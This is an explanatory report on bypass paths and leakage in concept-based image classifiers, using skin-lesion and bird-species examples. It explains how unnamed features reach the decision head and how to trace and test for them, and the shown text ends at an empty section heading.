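# Bypass Paths in Concept-Based Models: How to Find, Test and Declare Them

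## What a concept model promises and how a bypass breaks the promise

A concept-based model is a classifier that shows named scores alongside its decision. Each name refers to a property that a person could check in the input, such as the outline of a skin lesion or the colour of a bird's wing, and developers present the scores as the basis of the decision. Medicine is an obvious use because doctors already describe what they see in a standard vocabulary and reason from that description to a diagnosis.

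A model for photographs of skin lesions might display "irregular border: 0.9" and, underneath, "melanoma". A dermatologist would read the first line as a reason for the second. But the component that produces the diagnosis may also receive several hundred other numbers computed from the photograph, all unnamed and not displayed. The diagnosis could then rest on the border or almost wholly on the unnamed numbers, and the screen would look the same. A *bypass* is any path by which input features reach the decision without passing through the displayed scores. Other names for it in papers are side-channel, residual and sidepath.

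This model is invented, but its design has been published. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for medical images, including skin lesions, whose final layer receives the concept features joined end to end with the image features they come from. The concept features are weighted sums of the image features, and the final layer also takes only weighted sums. A final layer given only the image features could therefore reproduce every decision of the combined one, so the architecture doesn't force the classifier to rely on the concepts.

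### The strict bottleneck

A neural image classifier has two main parts. The backbone turns pixels into features, a list of numbers that are useful for the task but have no names. The head, the last part, turns its inputs into the decision; in medicine it is often called the diagnostic head. For each possible answer, the head computes a logit, a raw score that can be any real number, and a fixed formula converts logits into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question the formula is the sigmoid, $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$, so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 gives 0.9. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on labelled examples.

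Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the design that later work builds on or departs from. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named concepts and then predicts the decision from those concepts. If $x$ is the input, $g$ maps it to $k$ concept scores and $f$ maps the scores to the decision:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

In a strict bottleneck, the head $f$ receives only the displayed concept scores and never the input $x$. The idea predates Koh and colleagues, who cite systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals. Ordinary neural networks soon overtook those systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues added a simple way to turn a modern network into a CBM. The developer resizes one layer to $k$ units, one per concept, and adds a loss that pulls each unit towards its concept label. This requires every training example to have concept labels $c$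 as well as the right answer $y$.

They compared three ways to train the two functions. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels, $f$ learns to predict the answer from the *true* labels, and the two meet only when the model is in use. The head has then never encountered $g$'s mistakes. Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ to $g$'s predictions, so the head can adapt to them. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

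$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ is the loss on the decision, $L_{C_j}$ the loss on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. As $\lambda$ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier with $k$ units that happen to carry labels. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for knee X-rays and $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds. A low value gives the decision loss a great deal of freedom to reshape the concept scores, so a developer who reports "joint training" without $\lambda$ has left out something a careful reader needs.

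### Inspecting and correcting

Concept models are appealing because they are meant to let a user inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it, and correct the decision by correcting those concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, call these two properties interpretability and intervenability.

With a strict bottleneck, the displayed concept scores are the only information the head receives, so two photographs with identical scores must get identical diagnoses. If the head is also a weighted sum, the user can work out how much each concept contributed. A bypass lets other information reach the diagnosis, so two lesions with the same displayed scores can receive different diagnoses.

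A readable head does not restore the guarantee. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) give the example of a head that computes a weighted sum in which one input is an unnamed unit that already encodes the answer. A reader can follow the arithmetic from that unit to the decision without learning anything about the reasons for the decision.

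Users correct the model through *concept intervention*, in which they set one or more concept values by hand and observe how the decision changes. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a radiologist notices that the model has scored an X-ray artefact as a bone spur, sets that concept to "absent", and lets the head recompute the severity of the arthritis. The same operation answers what-if questions, such as whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if the joint space were normal. Because an intervention changes a value inside the model and not the patient's knee, it shows how the model's decision depends on the concept values but doesn't show what causes arthritis. Many heads take logits as input, and no single logit value is correct for "present", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

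A bypass can prevent a correction from changing the diagnosis, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a strict head computes the melanoma logit as $-1 + 2 \times (\text{border score})$. At a border score of 0.9, the logit is 0.8 and the probability of melanoma is 0.69. A dermatologist who finds the border regular lowers the score to 0.1, which reduces the logit to −0.8 and the probability to 0.31, so the diagnosis changes. If a bypass adds 3 to the logit for this photograph, the probability starts at 0.98. The same correction lowers it only to 0.90, and the diagnosis is still melanoma.

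The bypass contributes 3 both before and after the edit, as it normally does in such models. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), an intervention updates only the path from concept to decision and leaves the side-channel input at its predicted value. If the unnamed features also carry information about the border, the head keeps using the old evidence after the user has overruled it. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that although a direct connection from input to decision could make up for missing concepts, users could then no longer intervene cleanly on a single concept, since the connection "might also be implicitly reasoning about that concept".

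### Bypass, leakage and wrong evidence

A bypass is one of three faults that can make displayed concepts misleading, and a strict bottleneck rules out only that one.

*Leakage* is information carried by a concept's representation beyond what the named concept means. Suppose joint training produces border scores near 0.91 for melanomas with irregular borders and near 0.84 for harmless moles with equally irregular borders. A reader would take both scores to mean "irregular", but the head can use the difference between them to predict the diagnosis, even though no path bypasses the scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage using mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ leaks information about the decision $Y$ when $I(\hat{C}_i;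 Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, meaning that it is more informative about the decision than the true concept value $C_i$. A representation can leak information about other concepts in the same way.

Espinosa Zarlenga counts a bypass as a kind of leakage, treating the unnamed features as one more concept representation. Distinguishing the two is useful in practice because a developer can replace the bypass input with a constant without changing the displayed scores, but can't remove leaked information separately from the concept, since the same number encodes both. Both terms apply to concept embedding models (CEMs), which display one score per concept but pass the head a longer vector for each, and that vector can contain information the score doesn't show.

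The remaining fault is that a score can be based on the wrong evidence. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a "curved beak" score that a model computes from the general look of the species. The score may be right nearly every time, and the head may use nothing but scores, yet the beak itself has no effect on the score. This also undermines correction by users, because the head learned during training to treat the score as evidence of species. A user who looks at the beak and changes the score supplies a value with a different meaning from the one the head learned.

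### Why designers add a bypass

Designers know that a bypass weakens the explanation, but they add one because concept lists usually leave something out, and a strict bottleneck then reduces accuracy. *Concept incompleteness* means that the true concept values do not contain all the information needed for the decision, so detecting the concepts better cannot fix it.

*DermKG* (Huang, Li and Lin, 2026) measures how accurately skin diseases can be identified from concepts alone. It uses 3,230 photographs covering 113 diseases, on which dermatologists had marked 48 concepts as present or absent. The photographs yield only 813 distinct descriptions, and one of these, "plaque" plus "erythema" (a raised, reddened patch), fits 11.1% of them. A head that receives only the description must give the same answer every time that description occurs, so the best it can do is name the most common disease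 among the photographs that share it. This gives the right disease for 38.9% of photographs. With nine broad categories instead of individual diseases, the best possible accuracy is 77.6%, compared with 65.1% for always answering "inflammatory". These ceilings are optimistic, because Huang and colleagues chose the most common answers using the same photographs they scored. They also apply only to yes-or-no concepts. Graded scores could distinguish more lesions, but the extra detail could be either information about the concept or leakage.

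The shortfall also appears on a larger collection. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, pooled 20,411 records from four sources, described them with the same 48 concepts, and trained classifiers to sort them into nine diagnostic groups. Classifiers given only the concepts reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.856, on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same type of classifier reached 0.891 when given unnamed image features instead. Part of that modest gap may come from the labels. A language model extracted the concepts from written text for more than half of the records, and any feature the text did not mention counted as absent.

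An easy remedy for such gaps is to let the model also use unnamed features. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) used eight concepts from dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, such as the blue-whitish veil that can indicate melanoma. They thought the list might lack some descriptors of skin lesions, so they added a second predictor that works directly from the image features. Hu and colleagues gave much the same reason for their design. The table compares an unrestricted classifier, a model limited to concepts, and a hybrid CBM, whose head receives both concept scores and unnamed features.

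| Source and images | Measure | Unrestricted | Concepts only | With bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, HAM10000 (skin lesions) | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, ISIC (skin lesions) | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, CIFAR-100 (everyday images, 100 classes) | Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Hu and colleagues, HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Accuracy | 99.13% | 93.61% | 99.00% |

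The bypass recovers most of the loss in every row, though the ISIC figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.056. The loss varies a good deal, and on HAM10000 the eight concepts used by Yuksekgonul and colleagues were nearly enough without the bypass.

A strict bottleneck sometimes loses no accuracy. Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays labelled with ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, which radiologists use directly to grade arthritis. On a scale from 0 to 3, strict bottlenecks with sequential or joint training had a typical error of 0.418, against 0.441 for the unrestricted model. Whether a concept list is complete therefore depends on the decision it is used for, and a list that suffices for a coarse diagnosis can fail badly for a fine one.

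Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are normally incomplete, because labelling many concepts on every example is expensive and nobody can be sure in advance which concepts a future task will need. On this view, an accurate model must have some route for the missing information. That is a fair reason to build the route, but it doesn't help users of the finished model, who see the same named scores whether or not the route exists.

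### CUB, the standard test bed

Much of the evidence about concept models comes from one collection of bird photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and the task is to name the species. For each photograph, a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, marked 312 visual attributes as present or absent and noted how certain they were of each judgement. CUB also records the positions of 15 body parts, which lets researchers check where in the picture a score comes from.

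Most studies use a reduced version that Koh and colleagues prepared. The crowdworkers' marks were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, every crow counts as black-winged. They then kept the attributes that were still present in at least ten species after the vote, which left 112. These fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour or size. Researchers usually intervene on a whole group at once, because a user who reports a red wing also rules out a black one.

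The vote gives every photograph of a species the same labels, so a crow is labelled black-winged even when its wings are out of frame. Saralajew and colleagues found that these per-species labels agree with the original per-image labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They also point out that a model could score perfectly on the per-species concepts by recognising the species and looking up its labels, without checking the image for any of them.

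The vote also makes the 112 concepts complete, since each species has its own profile. Even so, the independently trained bottleneck of Koh and colleagues misidentified 24.0% of the test photographs, against 17.5% for the unrestricted model. Because no concepts are missing, the difference must have another cause, such as mistakes in predicting the concepts or a head too simple to combine them well. A bypass may therefore improve accuracy even when the concept list is complete.

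Researchers shorten the concept list to study what happens when concepts are missing. The version that Espinosa Zarlenga calls CUB-Incomplete keeps 7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which together contain 22 concepts. The photographs and the 200 species stay the same.

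## Reading the architecture: the ways unnamed features reach the head

A bypass is a connection that a developer built into a concept model's design, so anyone who can read the code can find it before running the model.

Debot and Marra give a general form that covers the main published designs. A concept predictor turns the input $x$ into concept values $c$, a bypass predictor turns the same input into something else, $z$, and the head turns both into the decision $y$:

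$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

The sum runs over all possible pairs of $c$ and $z$ and weights the head's output for each pair by that pair's probability. Most models compute a single list of scores $\hat c$ and a single $\hat z$, so the sum has one term and the head runs once. The strict bottleneck is the special case in which $z$ has size zero, as Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. In the other designs, $z$ may be a list of features, a single score or the choice of a rule. A choice of rule is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't look like an input.

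### Extra features and added scores

The simplest bypass puts unnamed numbers next to the named ones. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) defines a hybrid CBM as a bottleneck with $k$ units trained on concept labels and $\gamma$ units trained without any. The head computes $\hat y=f([\hat c, z])$, where $[\hat c, z]$ is the list of concept scores $\hat c$ followed by the list of unnamed values $z$. The user sees only $k$ of the $k+\gamma$ numbers the head receives.

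Unnamed units may not hold the concepts missing from the list. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They drew three independent random quantities, treated whether each was positive as a concept, and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. One model had labelled units for two of the concepts and a spare unit for the third. On average the spare unit predicted the missing concept no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.4, give or take 0.4 between runs. Sometimes it held information about the two named concepts instead. A developer therefore can't conclude from the design alone that the bypass holds "whatever the concepts leave out".

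The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* splits the backbone's features into two separate parts, one for the concepts and one for a side-channel that bypasses them, and reduces the side-channel to one number per class. But the two parts can still encode the same property of the picture, and because a classifier needs only one number per class to express its answer, the side-channel can determine the prediction by itself.

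Yuksekgonul and colleagues add the unnamed part at the end, as a second score. They call this design PCBM-h, for hybrid post-hoc CBM. For each concept they train a linear classifier to separate 50 pairs of pictures with and without it, which gives a direction in the space of image features $a$. The concept score is the position of a new picture along that direction, so all the scores together are a matrix multiplication, $\hat c = Pa$. The logit for a class is

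$$\ell = w\hat c + ra + b,$$

where $w$ and $r$ are rows of weights and $b$ is a constant. The user sees $\hat c$ and $w$, while $ra$ enters as one extra number per class.

Substituting $\hat c = Pa$ gives $\ell = (wP+r)a+b$. A change in $r$ can cancel any change in $w$, so many splits between concepts and remainder produce identical decisions. The order of training determines which split the model learns. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit $w$ first, freeze it, and then fit $r$, so deleting $r$ restores the original concept-only model.

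*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes the same design as one head over the joined list $[\hat c, a]$. The two forms are algebraically equivalent, since a weighted sum over a joined list is the sum of two weighted sums, but they can be trained differently. If a developer trained the joined head all at once, the concept weights would adapt to the presence of $a$, and deleting $a$ would leave weights that were never trained to work without it. A reader therefore needs the training script as well as the equation to know how the weights were trained. Some language models use the same additive form, with a remainder added to the named concepts.

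### A vector behind each score

In a CEM the bypass is harder to see, because every number that enters the head belongs to a named concept. For each concept $i$, the network computes two vectors of length $m$ from the photograph: $\hat c_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat c_i^{-}$ for "absent". A weighted sum of all $2m$ numbers, passed through a sigmoid, gives the displayed score $\hat p_i$. The head receives the mixture

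$$\hat c_i=\hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+}+(1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}.$$

In this invented example, two lesions have the same border score but get opposite diagnoses. Let $m=2$, let the score be the sigmoid of 0.2 plus the sum of the four numbers in the two vectors, and let the "absent" vector be $(0,0)$ for both lesions. The "present" vector is $(2,0)$ for the first lesion and $(0,2)$ for the second, so both get a border score of 0.90. The head receives $(1.8, 0)$ for the first and $(0, 1.8)$ for the second. If its weights are $(1,-1)$, the logits are 1.8 and −1.8, which are opposite diagnoses. A dermatologist who confirms the irregular border by setting both scores to 1 moves the logits further apart, to 2 and −2.

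Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that this extra capacity is better than a hybrid CBM's because concept labels supervise it. But the labels directly constrain only the score, one weighted sum of the $2m$ numbers, and the decision loss can shape the rest.

Descriptions of the CEM head also differ. The original paper uses a single linear layer and mentions more complex heads as an option, while Debot and Marra describe the head as a neural network. The head of a particular model therefore has to be identified from its code, not from the architecture's name.

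### A bypass that selects the rule or the weights

In other designs, the unnamed features determine which calculation the head performs, rather than entering it alongside the concepts. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR), which learns a small set of logic rules. In each rule, every concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. A neural network called the selector takes the photograph itself as input and selects a rule, and the head checks whether the concept scores satisfy it. The user sees the scores and the selected rule, but nothing that explains the selection.

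Debot and colleagues prove that this model can match any yes-or-no classifier with only three rules, whatever the concepts are. The first rule has no conditions, so it always gives "yes". The second requires every concept to be present, and the third requires them all to be absent. To output "yes", the selector uses the first rule. To output "no", it uses the second if at least one concept scores below 50%, and otherwise the third. The concepts then don't influence the decision, and the selector becomes what the paper calls "a proxy for y". To discourage this, Debot and colleagues train the rules to resemble typical concept patterns of the cases they apply to.

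The rulebook still has an advantage over a joined list of features, because anyone can read all the rules before the model goes into use. If every rule for "apple" requires "blue" to be absent, no selection can produce "apple" for an object the model scores as blue. A single rule without conditions removes that guarantee, so it is the first thing to look for.

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), builds a new rule for each input. Like a CEM, it has an unnamed vector behind each concept. One small network uses that vector to set the concept's role, present or absent, and another uses it to set the concept's relevance. The head then applies the finished rule to the displayed scores. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, an object scores 1 for soft, 0 for round and 1 for yellow. The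 networks produce the rule "not round and yellow", so the answer is "banana". A second object could have the same three scores but different vectors that lead to the rule "not round and not yellow", so the answer would be "not banana". In both cases the user sees a readable rule applied correctly, but not why the rule changed.

*Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (CBM-AUC; Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) combines two bypasses, unnamed units and weights that change with the input. Its decision is a weighted sum, $f(x)=\theta(x)^{\top}c(x)$, where $c(x)$ contains named and unnamed units and the network computes the weights $\theta(x)$ for each picture. Removing the unnamed units would leave the second bypass open, because one non-zero concept with a free weight can produce any logit. For example, a border score of 0.9 adds 1.8 to the logit when its weight is 2 and subtracts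 1.8 when its weight is −2. A training penalty keeps the weights stable under small changes, but two quite different pictures can still get very different weights.

On CUB, a strict bottleneck with the 112 named concepts misidentified 19.9% of the birds. CBM-AUC misidentified 18.3% with 16 unnamed units and 17.7% with 144, a difference within the spread between runs. Because adding unnamed units reduced the error so little, much of the improvement over the strict bottleneck may come from the variable weights, though the two kinds of model also differ in their training losses.

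### When the concepts restrict nothing

Some models with no extra connection offer no more protection than these. Suppose the backbone produces two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the best unrestricted classifier computes the melanoma logit as $3a_1-a_2$. A developer inserts two concepts, "irregular border" and "blue-whitish veil", each a weighted sum of the features, and trains a linear head on them:

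$$\begin{pmatrix}c_1\\c_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a_1\\a_2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \ell=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}c_1\\c_2\end{pmatrix}=3a_1-a_2.$$

The head has rebuilt the unrestricted classifier exactly. It can do the same if the developer replaces the two concepts with arbitrary combinations of features:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

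Two consecutive linear steps compose into one. If the concepts point in as many independent directions as there are features, a linear head can undo the first step and apply any weights to the features, so naming the concepts does not restrict what it can compute. With fewer concepts, some functions are out of reach. For example, a linear head given only $c_1=a_1+a_2$ cannot compute $3a_1-a_2$.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem and find it in several recent designs, including Label-Free CBM, which takes its concept names from a language model. They trained linear concept models on ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes, using random letter strings or Roman law terms as concepts, and accuracy stayed above 85%.

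As this report uses the terms, this is leakage rather than a bypass, because everything the head receives passes through the displayed scores. The user can no longer tell what those scores mean.

The arithmetic could also explain some published gains. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced 170 labelled concepts with 527 concepts taken from text descriptions, their concept-only model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 52% to 60%. They credit a more expressive set of concepts. But the new list was also three times as long, and a longer list gives a linear head more directions to use, whatever the words mean.

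The number of concepts needed to recover the features can be well below the number of features. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose the features of real pictures fill only an $m$-dimensional part of the feature space, so that $a=Uz$ for some list $z$ of $m$ numbers. Take at least $m$ random, meaningless concepts and pass them through an invertible function such as tanh, so that $c=\tanh(Pa)$. For every picture, a flexible head can invert the tanh to get $PUz$, solve for $z$, multiply by $U$ to recover $a$ exactly, and apply the original classifier. The proof shows that such a head exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it.

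Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear step that is harder to undo. They put a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, between two layers of the concept predictor. The choice of concepts then affected accuracy on ImageNet100, which was 85.5% with relevant concepts and roughly 25 points lower with random strings. They conclude that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the concepts. But random strings still gave about 60% accuracy on a task with 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%, so meaningless concepts still carried a great deal of information.

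An experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues supports the same conclusion with only two concepts. They trained a non-linear concept predictor to score whether a handwritten digit was a four and whether it was a five, using a dataset with no fours or fives. From those two scores, a second network classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% that the true concept values would give.

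### Readable inputs and readable functions

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model has *functional interpretability* if a person can follow the function that maps the head's inputs to the decision. It has *representation interpretability* if the decision depends only on interpretable inputs, which in a concept model are the named concepts. Designers often call a model interpretable because its head is a weighted sum or a set of rules, without distinguishing between these two properties.

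A weighted sum that relies on an unnamed unit encoding the answer has functional interpretability but not representation interpretability. If the unit always holds the same dummy value and the head is a large neural network, the decision depends only on named concepts, but nobody can follow how the head uses them. Debot and Marra count PCBM-h, CMR, DCR and CBM-AUC as functionally interpretable. All four have a bypass, so their representation interpretability depends on how much each trained model uses it.

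Neither test detects the linearity problem, because the head can be a weighted sum of named inputs even when the names are random strings. Debot and Marra say in a footnote that they assume the developer has already dealt with leakage.

### Tracing the inputs of the head

A developer or auditor can check a model by listing every tensor (array of numbers) that enters the head and following each one back to the input:

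1. Mark the displayed scores in the code, and treat everything between them and the decision as the head. Include anything that a later line adds to the logits.
2. List every tensor the head uses, with its size. Count weights, masks, gates and rule choices if the model computes them anew for each case. Weights that stay fixed after training don't count.
3. Follow each tensor backwards. If it reaches the photograph without passing through a displayed score, it is a bypass.
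4. Compare the displayed number with the one the head receives. A logit shown as a probability loses nothing, but a score rounded to one decimal place, or one that summarises a longer vector, does.
5. If the concept predictor and the head are both linear, multiply their matrices together. Compare the number of independent concept directions with the number of dimensions that the features actually fill.

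In the CUB version of CBM-AUC with 256 units, for example, the head multiplies two tensors of 256 numbers each, and only 112 of those 512 numbers are displayed concept scores. The table gives the result of the trace for each design, where $k$ is the number of concepts.

| Design | What the user sees | What else enters the head |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM | $k$ scores | $\gamma$ unnamed numbers |
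| PCBM-h | $k$ scores and their weights | One residual score per class |
| CEM | $k$ scores | Two vectors of length $m$ per concept, mixed by the score |
| CMR | $k$ scores and the selected rule | The selection, made from the photograph |
| DCR | $k$ scores and a rule | A role and a relevance for each concept, set by unnamed vectors |
| CBM-AUC | $k$ scores and their weights | Unnamed units, and a new weight for every unit |

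For the third step, an auditor can use software to hold the displayed scores constant and compute the derivative of the decision with respect to the pixels. A non-zero derivative proves that a bypass exists, but a zero derivative does not rule one out, because a selector that makes an all-or-nothing choice of rule gives a zero derivative almost everywhere.

If a complete trace finds no bypass, the decision depends only on the displayed scores. Tracing can't show how much a model uses a bypass, though, because models with the same architecture can use it to very different degrees. Debot and Marra trained a linear head on named concepts and unnamed units to judge whether faces in photographs were young, once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty on using the bypass. Accuracy was almost the same, at 84.9% and 84.8%. In the ordinary model, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed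 units, while in the penalized model they belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a similar effect from changing one training setting, the probability of randomly disabling the whole side-channel, with the architecture unchanged. When that probability was near zero, the concepts supplied less than half of the model's predictive gain, and raising it increased their share.

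## What theory shows about when a bypass is needed and when it does harm

Theory shows that a model might need a bypass if the concepts lack information that the decision depends on, or if the head is too simple to combine the concepts. It also shows that a bypass can make a user's correction backfire, even when the corrected value is true.

### Missing information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty before anyone sees the result and none afterwards. Conditional mutual information, $I(Y;X\mid C)$, is the amount by which the input $X$ would reduce uncertainty about the right answer $Y$ for someone who already knows the true concept values $C$:

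$$I(Y;X\mid C)=H(Y\mid C)-H(Y\mid X,C)$$

$H(Y\mid C)$ is the average uncertainty about the answer that remains when the concepts are known, and $H(Y\mid X,C)$ is what remains when the input is known as well. A concept set is incomplete when the difference between them, $I(Y;X\mid C)$, is greater than zero. Uncertainty that remains given the concepts is not enough to show incompleteness, because the input may not resolve it either. For example, if pathologists give different labels to lesions that look identical, the photograph can't settle the diagnosis any more than the concepts can, so a bypass would not help.

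In Mahinpei and colleagues' majority task, the answer is "yes" when at least two of three independent, fifty-fifty concepts are present. Suppose the model has names for only two of them. Those two agree half the time, which settles the answer. Otherwise the third concept decides, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, so $H(Y\mid C)$ averages half a bit. If the input reveals the third concept, $H(Y\mid X,C)$ is zero, so $I(Y;X\mid C)$ is also half a bit.

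A head that receives only the two true values is always right when they agree and can only guess when they disagree, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. In general, the ceiling is the average probability of the most likely answer given the concepts, which is what Huang and colleagues estimated for skin diseases:

$$\mathbb{E}_C\Big[\max_y\, p(y\mid C)\Big].$$

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, estimated such ceilings by training heads on the true concept labels. On a version of the majority task with mildly correlated concepts, removing one of the three concepts lowered accuracy from 100% to 78.6%. On HAM10K, where the task was to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, removing 8 of 18 concepts lowered it from 99.9% to 84.0%. On CUB, keeping 22 of the 112 concepts gave 83.6% accuracy. Mistakes in recognising concepts caused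 none of these losses, because the heads received the correct labels.

A strict bottleneck with graded scores can exceed this ceiling through leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained such models on complete and incomplete concept sets, and found more leakage with the incomplete sets in 14 of 15 comparisons. When the concepts were weakly supervised, accuracy barely fell with incomplete sets. So if a developer removes the bypass from a model with incomplete concepts and retrains it, the missing information may end up in the displayed scores, where it is harder to isolate.

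### A head that is too simple

A bypass can be useful even when $I(Y;X\mid C)=0$. Debot and Marra use the example of exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two values determine the answer completely, but a linear head can't compute it. Suppose the head's logit is $w_1c_1+w_2c_2+b$ and has to be positive for "yes" and negative for "no":

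- With neither concept present, $b<0$. With both present, $w_1+w_2+b<0$. Adding these gives $w_1+w_2+2b<0$.
- With only one present, $w_1+b>0$ and $w_2+b>0$. Adding these gives $w_1+w_2+2b>0$.

The two results contradict each other, so a linear head gets at most three of the four cases right. Debot and Marra's solution uses two unnamed units, one that is on when only $c_1$ is present and another when only $c_2$ is. The head adds the two and subtracts 0.5, which gives the right sign in all four cases.

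This bypass contains only combinations of the named concepts, but it can still make a user's correction ineffective. The network computes the two units from the photograph, so their values stay the same when the user changes $c_1$. The head can solve the task without putting any weight on the displayed scores, so the decision may not change.

The developer can avoid the bypass here by computing the product $c_1c_2$ from the displayed scores and giving it to the head. The logit $c_1+c_2-2c_1c_2-0.5$ is also right in all four cases. The head receives no information about the photograph beyond the displayed scores, and correcting $c_1$ also updates the product. A more flexible head would work too, though its calculation might be harder to follow.

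Debot and Marra found the same conflict in models trained to add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits themselves, so they are enough to determine the sum. Even so, models with linear heads were either accurate but dependent on the bypass, or independent of it but very inaccurate.

Because missing concepts and an overly simple head both lower accuracy, a developer has to find out which is the cause. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concept labels, starting with a linear one, then more flexible ones. They also suggest training an unrestricted model on the input to see what accuracy is possible. If a flexible head succeeds where the linear one failed, the concepts were sufficient and the linear head was too simple. If even the flexible heads do worse than the unrestricted model, the concept set is probably incomplete.

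### The case against letting information past the concepts

Researchers disagree about what to do when concepts are incomplete. Most of the argument is about leakage inside the concept representations, but it applies equally to a bypass, because in both cases the head uses information that the named concepts don't contain.

Parisini and colleagues object that a user can no longer supervise such a model. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy and displays concepts such as tumour grade, a measure of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. Training may lead the model to encode signs of spread in its concept values. In that case, a doctor reading the grade can't tell what the recommendation is based on. If the doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation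 may change for reasons unrelated to what grade means.

The lost information can be substantial. For example, Saralajew and colleagues found that the displayed scores of CEMs trained on CUB were not enough to reconstruct the models' decisions. Parisini and colleagues think CEMs may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. If concepts are incomplete and no more labels are available, they advise concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept model, at least with that dataset.

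Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the CBM training objective, which trains each concept's representation to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a representation could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective. Changing that representation by hand also changes the other information, so the result doesn't show the effect of the concept alone.

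Their remedy is a penalty that makes each representation predictable from its own concept. How much accuracy this loses depends on how much the concepts leave out. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on CUB fell from 77.6% for an ordinary CBM to 73.5%. On MPI3D, where the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that describe other properties of the image, it fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss "should not be viewed negatively", since concept accuracy stays about the same and the decisions rely less on unnamed information. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn how much accuracy the concepts can support, but a model with 24.9% accuracy is of little use for identifying shapes.

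They also suggest, as future work, adding a separate variable to hold the task-relevant information that the concepts lack. That variable would be a bypass. So even strong critics of leakage could accept extra information if it stayed out of the named representations. This would meet only part of the objection from Parisini and colleagues, because the doctor could trust the meaning of "tumour grade" again but still wouldn't know what else had influenced the recommendation.

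### The case for benign leakage

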